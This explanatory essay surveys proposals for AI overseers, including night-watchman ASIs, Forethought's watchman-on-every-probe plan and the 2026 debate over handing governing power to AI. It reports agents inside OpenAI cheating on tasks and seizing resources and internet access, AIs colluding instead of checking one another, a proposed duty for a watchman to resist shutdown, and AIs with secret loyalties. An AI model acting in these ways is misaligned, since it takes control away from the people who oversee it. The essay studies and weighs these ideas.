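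An alliance does have a weakness that a single overseer lacks. If one of the six changes sides, the alliance loses its majority, so a badly treated outsider can try to win over a member. Members might also hesitate to approve a restriction that the others could later turn against them. These checks would disappear if the members jointly built a new AI to enforce their agreement and gave up the power to change its orders. That would create a single overseer by treaty, without anyone winning a race. The members might well do this, because rivals that don't trust one another need some way to make their promises binding.

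### Experiments with groups of language models

Two simulations from 2024 tested how groups of AI agents behave when they have to share resources. In GovSim, by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, five agents, all running on the same language model, fish in a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and then they talk. If fewer than five tons are left, the fishery collapses. Otherwise the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit.

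The agents can each take ten tons from a full lake every month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons will grow back to 100. If they each take 15 tons, the remaining 25 tons will grow back to only 50, and trying to repeat the 75-ton catch will empty the lake.

The researchers tested 15 models on this and two similar problems. Most groups used up the resource, and even the best model made it last the full twelve months in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents that could not talk to one another took more. Groups did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

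In *Artificial Leviathan*, a simulation by Gordon Dai and colleagues, the agents had to obtain food to survive and could rob one another. The simulation is named after Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which argues that people without a ruler will fight until they agree to obey one. Similarly, conflict among the agents was widespread at first, but they then submitted to a single sovereign and became mostly peaceful.

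The simulation is weak evidence that independent AIs need a ruler. It was designed to explore Hobbes's theory, and its agents were language models, which learn from human writing. That writing contains many similar stories, which the agents may have been reproducing.

Real AI agents have since organized themselves without anyone asking them to. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the first anniversary of the book of the same name, describes groups of agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026. According to the post, the agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access, and they debated, pressured one another and chose leaders. Nobody controlled the conditions, so these events show only that separate agents can combine, not how often they would. They are also evidence against relying on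 AIs to check one another, because the AIs might cooperate instead.

None of these agents was close to superintelligent, and in the two simulations no agent could cut another's compute, withhold knowledge from it or stop it from leaving. The GovSim paper found that most groups failed because they did not work out the long-term effects of their own catches. A superintelligence would probably not make that mistake, but it could also work out whether it would gain more by permanently shutting the others out of the lake, which GovSim's rules did not allow.

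## 2025–2026: the night-watchman proposals

Two proposals, one from 2025 and one from 2026, describe a "night watchman", an overseer with very few duties. Such an overseer might prevent war and still leave everyone else to run their own affairs. It resembles Yudkowsky's Sysop, and its name comes from political philosophy.

### Nozick's minimal state

Robert Nozick described the night-watchman state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. This state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud and enforces contracts, so it doesn't help the poor or stop people from harming themselves. It keeps a monopoly on force, so it may break up a militia that threatens to stop it from doing its job.

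Nozick argued that such a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. People with no government would pay agencies to protect them, and in each area one agency would come to dominate. It would stop outsiders from punishing its clients by unreliable methods. Some of those outsiders would never have harmed an innocent client, so the agency would owe them compensation, which it could provide by protecting them too.

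He was wary of letting anyone strike first. He tentatively suggested that when an act would lead to harm only if the person later decided to do wrong, others may forbid it only if the person already plans to do so. Building an AI as powerful as the watchman seems to be such an act, since the AI might never attack anybody. Defenders of a ban can reply that the builder does not control what the AI will later decide. This reply is weaker for a superintelligence that wants to enlarge itself and knows its own intentions, though everyone else would have to take its word for them.

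### Neyman's proposal

In July 2025 Eric Neyman, who works on aligning AI, applied the idea to whole countries in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered something very similar in 2022, under almost the same name, but Neyman learned of this only after writing it.

Neyman assumes that developers have learned to build AIs they can trust, but argues that the arrival of superintelligence would still be dangerous. If many people had powerful AI, small groups could release engineered diseases. If one country was about to gain a decisive advantage, its rivals might start a nuclear war to prevent it. The proposal best fits a world in which the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, which is a year or two away. In that world, the two countries would agree to build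 a watchman together.

The watchman's main duty would be to prevent invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, while national police dealt with ordinary murders. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would first tell Russia that it could not win. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. Neyman accepts that the founding powers might insist on exceptions, such as leaving China free to invade Taiwan.

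Several of the other duties would restrict people and AIs that had attacked nobody:

| Duty | What it restricts | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or audit training runs that could produce a rival | Compute for other AIs | A rival could end the watchman's ability to keep the peace |
| Block early claims to space | Exit | Today's powers cannot speak for future people |
| Watch for preparations for mass killing | Privacy | A small group could cause a catastrophe |
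| Resist shutdown and unapproved changes | Everyone's control over the watchman | Whoever altered it could turn it against the others |
| Prevent extortion and permanent AI-enforced dictatorship | The powers of governments | Early bargains and regimes could bind people for ever |

Auditing the training of powerful AI would restrict developers less than banning it. A developer could go ahead if the watchman could confirm that the AI would do nothing the watchman has to prevent. This might require close oversight of the training, so the developer would give up secrecy in return for compute.

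Neyman also argues that the duty to stop rivals would not permanently limit how capable other AIs could become. As the watchman kept improving itself or built more powerful successors, it would permit others to become more capable too, so an AI that was too dangerous one year might be acceptable the next.

The ceiling would rise but always stay below the watchman's own level, so in the long run nobody could grow faster than the watchman. Suppose the watchman starts with ten times the compute of its largest rival and needs to keep at least twice as much. If its compute grows by 5% a year and the rival's would grow by 10%, it has to step in after about 35 years and limit the rival's growth to 5% a year from then on.

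To pay for its growth, the watchman might take part in the world economy, which Neyman thinks it could do ethically. But it would then compete with some of the firms whose training runs it inspects. It would see their best methods, and each run it refused would weaken a competitor. A fixed tax would avoid this conflict of interest, though someone would have to set it.

### Early claims to space

Neyman explains the duty to block claims by imagining a treaty of 1700 in which England gives the other major powers all of Canada in exchange for the entire Milky Way outside the Earth. Nobody today should honour it, Neyman argues, because the powers of 1700 could not speak for later people and did not understand how much they were giving up. For the same reasons, if Singapore bought a large part of the reachable universe and sent probes to settle it, the watchman should stop the probes.

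A reader of Neyman's post thought this duty unnecessary, because later powers would ignore such a claim. Spain and Portugal divided newly discovered lands in the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494, but they often renegotiated it and other countries mostly ignored it. That precedent may not hold for probes that copy themselves, since they could occupy and defend the territory. The duty is therefore most useful if defence between stars is easy. If attack is easier, later powers could take the territory back, though only by war.

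Neyman has not worked out how the watchman would open parts of space to claims over time, or what would count as a claim. According to *How do we settle the final frontier?* (Salter, 2026), the White House proclaimed on 3 November 2026 that the solar system was open to "the establishment of a permanent presence by American citizens". A large enough presence may have the same effect as ownership. Until the watchman opened some territory, even a group that wanted only one small star might have to stay at home.

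### Bargaining without the threat of war

Countries negotiate today knowing that either side could go to war if the talks fail. Another of Neyman's readers pointed out that if the watchman bans war, much depends on what happens instead when countries cannot agree. On Earth, everyone could keep what they already own, but nobody owns the stars, so space has no obvious equivalent.

In a simple bargaining model, two countries divide 100 units of unclaimed resources, and each gets what it would have had without a deal plus half of whatever the deal adds. If war would leave the stronger country with 50 units and the weaker with 10, a deal adds 40, and they divide the resources 70 to 30. If the watchman bans war and lets neither country take any of the resources until they agree, each would have nothing without a deal, so they divide the resources 50 to 50. The stronger country gets 20 fewer units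 this way, so it has a reason to oppose the watchman.

It might still agree if it valued peace on Earth at more than 20 units, or if the founders promised it a larger share of space. But that promise would mean settling the division of space before the watchman existed, and Neyman wants a watchman partly so that wiser people can settle such questions later.

Other readers doubted that major powers would ever give up invasion as a last resort. They also found the duty to prevent "underhanded" tactics too vague, since most negotiation uses some leverage. Neyman is more optimistic and compares the task to drafting the US Constitution. The states compromised over the slave trade and representation because almost any union was better for them than none. Such a compromise can harm those excluded from the talks, as enslaved people were and weaker AIs might be.

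### Who watches the watchman

One reader asked who would watch the watchman. Neyman offers several safeguards. The major powers would agree on a written specification of the watchman's duties, then inspect its training to check that nobody had hidden other instructions in it. A panel of humans or AIs could settle unclear cases, much as courts do, or the watchman could simulate a panel and follow its verdict. Neyman also considers dividing the watchman into three systems: one to choose an action, one to check that the action is within the watchman's powers, and one to carry it out.

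Inspection before launch is probably the most valuable of these, because humans can still refuse to switch the watchman on. A simulated panel is a much weaker check, since the watchman would be running the simulation. The three systems could restrain one another, unless training gave them all the same flaw. Another reader doubted that training could produce a neutral watchman. In some experiments, training an AI to misbehave in one narrow way changed its behaviour much more broadly, so an AI trained to keep the peace might acquire many other values too.

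The major powers could also amend the watchman's duties or retire it, but only by consensus. If each power has an independent 80% chance of accepting a justified change, the change passes 33% of the time with five powers and 11% of the time with ten. The consensus rule also blocks bad amendments, but if the watchman favoured one power, that power could keep it in place by refusing any change.

Neyman doesn't want the rules to name particular countries, because today's great powers may not matter in a century. Somebody would then have to decide who counts as a major power. The watchman's own limits on AI would help determine the answer, because they would affect which powers stayed strong.

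One reader thought a worldwide monopoly on force seemed alarmingly close to worldwide authoritarianism, and preferred watchmen with separate territories and free movement between them. The reader would count it as an advantage if a lax watchman let some people escape into space. Neyman considers a different pair, in which a Chinese watchman oversees the United States and its allies while an American one oversees everybody else. If the American watchman tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan, the Chinese one might try to block the intervention. Two watchmen of equal strength would therefore restrain each other, but also bring back some of the danger of war that Neyman wants a watchman to remove.

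### Property rights among the stars

A supplement to *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, covers the division of space that Neyman postponed. The main text describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group offers this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the scenario, the two governments limit AI without first creating an overseer. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that they would move about 98.5% of all AI chips into data centres that both sides can inspect, then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. The group calculates that a country that secretly kept the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan therefore works only for a limited time, and in 2040 the governments give trusted AIs the final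 say over dangers such as nuclear war.

The space supplement would give people claims to parts of the universe that they could later trade. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, an essay that criticizes the plan, reports that one option is to release 10% of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium, and another is to make people wait before they can sell. The supplement raises the concern that if people expect to divide the future according to bargaining power, they will compete for position during the approach to superintelligence and neglect safety.

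The supplement suggests that every probe sent to settle another star might carry a night-watchman ASI to enforce the claims by stopping the colony from seizing others' resources. The scenario also bans slavery and torture, but one participant in a discussion of *AI 2040* noted that it specifies no right for colonists to leave.

A watchman that only protects property could still severely limit both compute and exit. The critical essay points out that a digital mind needs usable energy to keep running, so the owner of a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. A person who had sold their claim would have no star to move to, and the watchman would stop them from taking even an unused one. Staged release has a similar effect, because somebody has to keep everyone out of the other 90% for the first century.

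The essay mainly proposes banning people from selling their shares. It compares tradable shares to the vouchers for state companies that Russians received after the Soviet Union collapsed. Most people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled the companies. A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion doubted that this would happen with galaxies, because there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. A ban on sales would at least ensure that everyone kept a place they could move to.

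### A watchman on every ship

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) develops the supplement's suggestion into a fuller plan. It starts from the problem Torres raised, that help from a distant government would arrive too late. Between galaxies the delay could be millions of years, and neighbours might prefer to stay at home and strengthen their own defences. Forethought notes that historical empires held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship once took to sail from England to Australia. Enforcement therefore has to be local and has to prevent violations instead of punishing them later.

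Easy defence would protect each colony from conquest, but Forethought gives three reasons why one badly run colony could still do enormous damage:

- **Wasteful racing.** Settlers might burn much of what they find, as in Hanson's model. Forethought is unsure how large this waste could be.
- **Disasters that spread.** A reckless or murderous colony might trigger vacuum decay, for example. Forethought cites an estimate by Damon Binder of about 25% that anyone could ever do this on purpose.
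- **Vast suffering.** A colony could become a "hell polis" of the kind Yudkowsky feared.

Avi Parrack had earlier argued on an effective altruism forum that breakaway civilizations need some form of government, regardless of whether attack or defence is easier. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2001.

Forethought thinks that with enough colonies, some will almost certainly go wrong, by the same arithmetic as Hanson's single-failure problem. It makes an exception for spreading disasters, because physics may rule them out everywhere. The other two dangers arise fairly independently in each colony, so they make a stronger case for a watchman in every one. The plan has seven main rules, two of them optional:

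1. Every probe leaving the solar system carries a watchman. Departures may have to wait until people have chosen its design and rules.
2. The watchman keeps a decisive strategic advantage in the colony. It may need to monitor heavy industry and make sure that any new superintelligence is either aligned with it or unable to interfere with it.
3. No probe leaves the colony without a copy of the watchman, or in breach of the rules against wasteful racing.
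4. The watchman prevents prohibited activities. It, or a delegate it trusts, probably has to audit how the colony uses compute and other resources.
5. People in different star systems can ask their watchmen to enforce contracts between them.
6. The watchman might collect taxes and spend them on public goods.
7. Legitimate authorities can update the rules, for example after everyone votes for a new prohibition.

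Forethought acknowledges that the first rule is stricter than necessary. A very slow probe, or one without self-copying technology, would threaten nobody. But nobody yet knows how capable a probe must be before it is dangerous, and a watchman sent later might be unable to catch or overpower the colony. These are reasons to wait for better knowledge, but they would no longer justify putting a watchman on a harmless ship once it was clear which probes are dangerous.

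The third rule would let colonists travel to any star open to them but not escape the overseer, which would go with them, as it would have done in a ship made of Yudkowsky's SysopMatter. Forethought holds that colonists should not be free to go off and govern themselves entirely. By contrast, the investor Peter Thiel has written that outer space offers "a limitless possibility for escape from world politics".

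Colonists might want the contracts in the fifth rule. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to use some of his resources to produce as much happiness as possible. In return, Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run copies of Earl. Without a watchman to check, Earl could keep his side of the bargain for two million years before learning that Andy had cheated.

The sixth rule goes beyond Nozick's minimal state, because Forethought's examples of public goods include scientific research and moral projects as well as defence.

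Updates would be slow. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a vote that included its inhabitants would take at least five million years, and the result would take another 2.5 million to reach them. The expansion of the universe will eventually put some settlements beyond the reach of any message, and nobody outside could then change their rules. Updates also create a security risk, because anyone who learned to forge the orders could corrupt every watchman.

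The seventh rule could also lead the watchmen to keep secrets. If somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe, Forethought wants all the watchmen to know, so that they can prevent it, but it doesn't specify what they would tell the inhabitants. A watchman might stop a scientist's experiment and refuse to say why. Forethought expects that the watchmen won't need updates about new dangers, because people will probably have discovered the main ones before they leave the solar system.

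### The costs Forethought admits

Forethought calls its plan a "lock-in event". Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could permanently prevent moral and social progress, while a hostile colony could find a gap in rules that are too narrow or rewrite rules that are too easy to change. The plan would also make the future worse for people who value privacy and self-government, because the watchman would have to detect superweapons, unauthorized launches and attempts to disable it. Forethought replies that the main alternatives to its plan, such as filling the universe with a single kind of happy mind or letting a wise AI make every important decision, would leave people even less freedom.

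Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. The watchmen could be temporary too, switching themselves off once settlers had filled every reachable star system and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Most lives might come after that, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance.

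The switch-off would have two drawbacks. As Forethought concedes, it would end the protection against vast suffering, one of the three reasons for having watchmen. And because the stars within a galaxy mostly stay together even as galaxies drift apart, one colony's disaster could still destroy its whole galaxy.

Forethought would not trust any present government with this much surveillance, because tools that find terrorists can also find dissidents. It would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the watchmen would enforce only the narrow set of rules. It thinks people will probably be able to build AI systems with provable security and precisely specified powers.

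Such a proof is easier to imagine for some rules than for others. Whether a program is suffering is a much less definite question than whether a departing ship carries a copy of the watchman, and a proof that the watchman follows its definition of suffering would not show that the definition is right. The guarantee is therefore hardest to give for the rule on suffering, which requires the closest inspection of private computing.

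Forethought also wants the watchmen to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, across all civilizations and the whole future, is far below one. If settlers reached a million star systems in each of a billion galaxies, and each system had one watchman, there would be 10¹⁵ watchmen. Keeping the expected number of failures below 0.01 would then require each watchman to have less than a one in 10¹⁷ chance of ever failing. Testing alone could not establish such a figure, so the plan depends on backups, error correction and mathematical proof.

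### One design or twenty

If every watchman had the same design, one bug could affect every colony at once, and no colony would be strong enough to resist. Builders could reduce this danger by using several very different designs to enforce the same rules. But Forethought points out that more designs also raise the chance that at least one is flawed and lets a star system go rogue.

For example, suppose that each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If all colonies share one design, it fails everywhere with probability 1%. If they use twenty independent designs, the chance that at least one fails somewhere is

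1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

The chance that all twenty designs fail is practically zero. On average, 1% of colonies get a flawed watchman whether there is one design or twenty, so the choice depends on how far a failure spreads. If one failure destroys everybody, twenty designs are about 18 times as dangerous as one. If a failure ruins only the colonies that use the flawed design, twenty designs almost guarantee that most colonies survive.

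Between these extremes, let *s* be the chance that the failure of one design spreads to everyone. With twenty designs, the chance of losing everything is

1 − (1 − 0.01*s*)²⁰,

which is below 1% only if *s* is below about 5%. Vacuum decay would spread to everything within reach, so it favours a single design that people have checked as carefully as possible. A watchman that became a tyrant would favour many designs, provided the neighbouring watchmen could contain it.

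The flaws might not be independent, because all the designs would enforce the same rules. If half of the 1% comes from mistakes in the rules, twenty designs still have a 0.5% chance of all failing together and about a 10% chance that at least one fails.

Builders could also put three independently designed watchmen on every ship and let them act only by majority. The colony would then be in danger only if at least two of the three were flawed, which has a probability of about 0.03%. If every ship carried the same three, this arrangement would be much better than either of the others. It works only if none of the three can overpower the other two, so each colony would depend on a balance of power between superintelligences.

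### Whether the duties can stay narrow

Both proposals would have the watchman prevent a short list of acts, such as invading a country or destroying the universe. Its duty to remain dominant is much broader and may cover anything that could make another mind strong enough to resist it, including a better chip, a more efficient algorithm, an alliance, or knowledge of a flaw in the watchman.

Technical progress could greatly increase what the watchman has to inspect. Alexander warns that an AI that now takes a city-sized data centre to train may later need only a university's hardware, and that stopping this trend entirely could require measures that seem authoritarian. If a dangerous AI needs a million chips now and the number halves every year, one chip will be enough after 20 years. A watchman that began by auditing a few large data centres would then have to audit every computer.

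The hardware that a dangerous mind needs cannot keep shrinking forever, because physics sets a minimum. Forethought hopes that watchmen will have to monitor only large industrial technology, not every individual. A watchman with a large lead could also ignore minds that run on little hardware, unless one of them could build a weapon that no lead protects against. Nobody yet knows whether such weapons are possible, so the surveillance might not stay limited.

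A watchman could inspect everything and still act on very little of it. Under either proposal, people who never try to build a superintelligence might be about as free as the proposal's supporters intend. A mind nearly as capable as the watchman would be much more restricted, because the watchman would inspect its training, limit its growth, hide weaknesses from it and accompany it wherever it went.

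The duties are narrow for humans and modest programs but not for a potential rival, which might not win its independence even by proving that it was peaceful. It might qualify under Neyman's audits by showing that it would do nothing the watchman has to prevent. But Neyman also wants the watchman to stop comparably powerful AIs that are not aligned with it, and Forethought would require every new superintelligence to be either aligned with the watchman or too weak to interfere. A peaceful mind that rejected some of the watchman's rules might therefore have to stay weak forever.

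Even the listed duties can force the watchman to take political positions. One of Neyman's readers asked what it would do if a state began a genocide against a regional group and the group tried to secede. It could intervene, let other countries intervene, or keep them out, and each choice would help one side. To choose, it would have to decide who was the aggressor and when people may leave a state, and a rule against invasion does not settle either question.

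A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested a trial, before anyone leaves the solar system, to test how much restriction is necessary. People would get ten times their present resources instead of an immediate share of the universe, see what went wrong, and then get ten times more. The reader counted about seven further steps before each person had a full share of the Sun's energy. Messages would still arrive within hours during the trial, so people could correct the rules before sending copies of the watchman to places too far away for corrections to arrive in time.

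## October–December 2026: the dispute over giving AI governing power

In the last three months of 2026, the argument over overseers spread from forums and research groups to newspapers. It was now mainly about handover, the deliberate transfer of governing power from humans to AI, which would give AI far more than a peacekeeping role. Some people wanted AI to make most important decisions, which would include how much compute people get, what they may know and where they may go.

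### Government as a service

In October Scott Alexander published the essay *Against Against Handover*. As Michael Parekh (2026) summarizes it in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, the essay's central distinction is between two views that critics tend to confuse. "Successionism" holds that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if humans suffer for it, and almost everyone in AI safety rejects it. "Handoverism" puts human interests first but holds that giving aligned AIs control may serve those interests best. It treats government as a service that people should get from whoever provides it best. Alexander finds this view plausible.

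He calls the boldest version "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes his suggestion that people just ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The central government in Alexander's 2014 essay *Archipelago* existed partly to guarantee that people could leave their islands. A godlike AI might protect the same freedom, or it might decide that people are better off staying, and nobody could overrule it.

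The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog had made a fuller case in June, in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026). The blogger argued that designers could make an AI more virtuous than evolution made people, and that it could better understand hard problems, such as how to divide up space, and respond to dangers that develop too fast for human decisions. Bentham's Bulldog wants this AI to keep thinking about ethics and to change its values when it finds good arguments, because today's moral beliefs probably contain serious mistakes.

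People would first need strong evidence that the AI was not secretly scheming, that its preferences were coherent and that it was good at moral philosophy. They would also want to see it succeed at something with lower stakes, such as running a company, and then share big decisions with it for a while. These precautions are sensible, but they fit badly with the wish for an AI that revises its values, because they can test only the values it has before the handover, not those it will reach after a thousand years of reflection. Jim Fehlinger worried in 2001 that a Sysop might drift by accident, but this AI would be designed to change.

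Bentham's Bulldog compares handing power to AI with representative democracy, in which voters already hand power to others. But voters could not dismiss a dominant AI as they can their representatives. One suggested route is to give digital minds political rights, so that they eventually make nearly all the decisions by outnumbering everyone else. If a million digital voters doubled every month, they would outnumber eight billion humans after 13 months. Whoever owned the hardware could decide elections by choosing which minds to copy.

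The argument also gives a benevolent overseer a new motive for restricting others. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future without any shared moral aim would have less than 10% of the value of one based on a compromise between reasonable moral views. The compromise would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible future, so a future without a shared aim would have less than 1%. An AI that accepted these guesses might conclude that a weaker superintelligence would waste more than 99% of any star it used for its own harmless projects. The AI could then refuse to let the weaker mind leave, even if it did not fear that mind and wanted nothing for itself.

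Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which humans keep the resources near Earth and AIs use distant regions to create as much value as possible. This would protect people who stay near Earth, but people who wanted to live far away under human rules couldn't do so.

One objection to handing power to AI is that it would disenfranchise humans. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the decisions could affect billions of times as many beings as there are humans. If there are a billion future beings for each living human, and each gains only a millionth of what a living human loses, the total gain is a thousand times the total loss. This reasoning would permit as much as the 2001 argument from tortured simulations.

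### Self-determination and consent

Teslo, a scientist and writer, published her essay on 11 November. It begins with a developer at a large AI company, who told her that a hopefully benevolent "AI God" would end up ruling everyone. He did not prefer this outcome, but saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived and thought it much better than everybody dying.

Her main objection is that even if all goes well, people become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilization they no longer direct. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also doubts that anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent.

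Better testing might one day remove that last doubt, but even a good ruler would lack people's consent if nobody had chosen it. Supporters could reply that people might vote for a handover. A vote would be much better than a decision by one company, but if nobody could undo the result, the voters would also be deciding for their descendants. Eric Neyman raised the same objection to letting today's powers claim the galaxy.

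Two weeks later, Jack Despain Zhou, who writes the newsletter Tracing Woodgrains, argued in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) that no AI can be perfectly aligned with humanity, because even a single person has conflicting wills. A permanent peace between those wills would create permanent losers, "who are right to reject their own disempowerment". He concluded that nobody could trust any single force with authority over all of them, and wrote that he does "not consent".

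This objection is strong against an AI that claims to carry out the will of humanity, since there may be no such will. It is weaker against a night watchman, which would need only a short list of acts that almost everybody wants to prevent. But even a watchman would make permanent losers of one group, the minds that want to become its equals. Zhou also thinks conflict between wills is often productive, but this is true only if the losers survive.

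### What Amodei said and what he denied

On 25 November Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a report by Madison Mills on views inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. An old company slide had described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

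Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive:

- In February he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI.
- In the same month he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In 2024 he predicted that AIs could lead scientific research and give orders to humans.
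- In an essay that year he described one possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans.

He had also said that there would be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic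 CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Axios stood by its report. Anthropic had gone public the week before, so the company and its rivals both had money at stake in their public image.

The distinction between governing and completing a task works well for cars but poorly for the distribution of resources. An AI that assigns hardware in a data centre is completing a task, but if digital minds live there, the AI is also deciding which of them run and how fast. An AI could therefore acquire much of an overseer's power one task at a time.

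Amodei also said that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to gain efficiency or security. Taken literally, this principle rules out the most common justification for an overseer's restrictions. But he also thinks it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, including the autonomous development of more powerful systems. The principle seems to protect only humans' self-determination, so a weaker AI could not count on it.

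Commentators disagreed about the denial. The Straits Times (2026) noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* that Amodei had not addressed his previous remarks on the topic, although Castro reports that he pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he favoured democratic oversight. On 4 December Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he doubts that the 2023 slide ever went through full corporate approval. Connor Williams disagreed the next day in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026). He calls Amodei's support for handover "a reasonable inference from his writing" and from the much more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders. One of them, the co-founder Tom Brown, said in a 2025 interview that he expected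 a "handoff", according to Parekh.

Mills's list only partly supports Williams. Most of the remarks concern particular jobs, and the one about distributing resources describes a possibility. Statements by Amodei's colleagues are better evidence about the company than about him.

It is also unclear how common the view is. Based on impressions from conversations rather than a survey, Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of it, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the companies. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation of handover a "silent consensus" and told Mills that people who expect handover don't always think it is good. The alignment researcher Jan Leike publicly rejected Ball's description.

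Mowshowitz thinks the companies' intentions matter less than their lack of an alternative. The only plan he knows of that avoids handover without being at least as bad is not building superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed another, in which humans use AI to monitor AI, and aligned systems stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them too weak to endanger the world. This would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to impose one. His plan keeps humans in charge but still limits how capable some AIs can become, so people can reject handover and still want most of an overseer's restrictions.

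Power might also pass to AI without anyone deciding to transfer it. The Straits Times reports that Claude was already writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told an interviewer that his biggest fear is that within 5 to 20 years, no human will understand finance, politics or science. People would then be unable to check a decision even if officials published every record.

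### Five arrangements and the appeals they allow

Parekh illustrates Alexander's essay with a slider that starts at "Today: humans" and passes through five arrangements: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. "Kemalist AI" presumably refers to the Turkish army, which considered itself the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and removed several elected governments. The next two names suggest an AI head of government and an assembly of benevolent AIs. Parekh prefers billions of AIs working for eight billion people, which resembles Naam's "Plural" world.

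The table shows what each name, taken literally, would mean for someone the ruler cut off from compute, knowledge or travel.

| Arrangement | Who could cut off whom | What appeal there would be |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | The AI could remove a government that broke the constitution | Citizens would keep their courts and elections, but the removed government could appeal only to the AI |
| President Claude | The AI could restrict anyone, within the powers of the office | Courts, the legislature and the next election |
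| Parliament of Angels | A majority of the AIs could restrict any minority, human or artificial | Persuading enough members to change their votes |
| Night Watchman | The watchman could restrict potential rivals, and anyone preparing a catastrophe | A review panel, or a joint decision by the major powers |
| God | The AI could withhold anything from anyone | Persuading the AI |
| Billions of AIs | Governments, or companies that run the hardware, could cut off users | Courts, or another supplier |

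The watchman is close to God on the slider, despite its few duties, because nobody could easily remove it. A president would make far more decisions, but voters could remove a president. A would-be rival might get no more sympathy from the watchman's panel than from a god.

Most of these appeals depend on who controls the army and police. Losing an election removes President Claude only if they accept the result, and if copies of Claude run them too, the president decides whether to leave. An assembly offers a real second opinion only if its members think differently, because if all the angels are copies of one model, a losing minority is appealing to the same mind that ruled against it.

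The same problem could affect the billions of AIs. If they all ran on the servers of three companies, a person refused by all three would have no other supplier. A court could order the companies to serve that person, but this again requires a government strong enough to overrule them.

People could appeal against the godlike AI's decisions only to the AI itself. Appealing may help if the AI changes its mind when it hears a good argument, as Bentham's Bulldog hopes. A weaker superintelligence would probably argue better than a human, though less well than the AI it was trying to persuade. People might also hesitate to complain because they could not do so anonymously. Zhou found that Claude Fable 5.2 could often identify him from his unpublished essays, and sometimes from only ten or twelve messages in a conversation.

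### Who would direct an overseer

Several arguments for handover assume that an aligned AI would serve everybody, but it could instead be aligned with the few people who control it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) identify three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to them, somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems that are hard to detect, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

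Human rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, and loyal AIs would remove that check. Secret loyalties would be especially dangerous in a handover, because people might vote to give power to an AI they believed was neutral. The AI could then restrict its masters' rivals one by one and give a plausible safety reason each time.

On 26 November, an author writing as "nonplus" estimated a probability of about 23% that control of the future ends up with fewer than 25 people, in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AIs reliably carry out their controllers' intentions.

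The post divides the danger into routes and gives each a probability. The two most likely are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve a head of government make up most of the total probability. Routes that involve just the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

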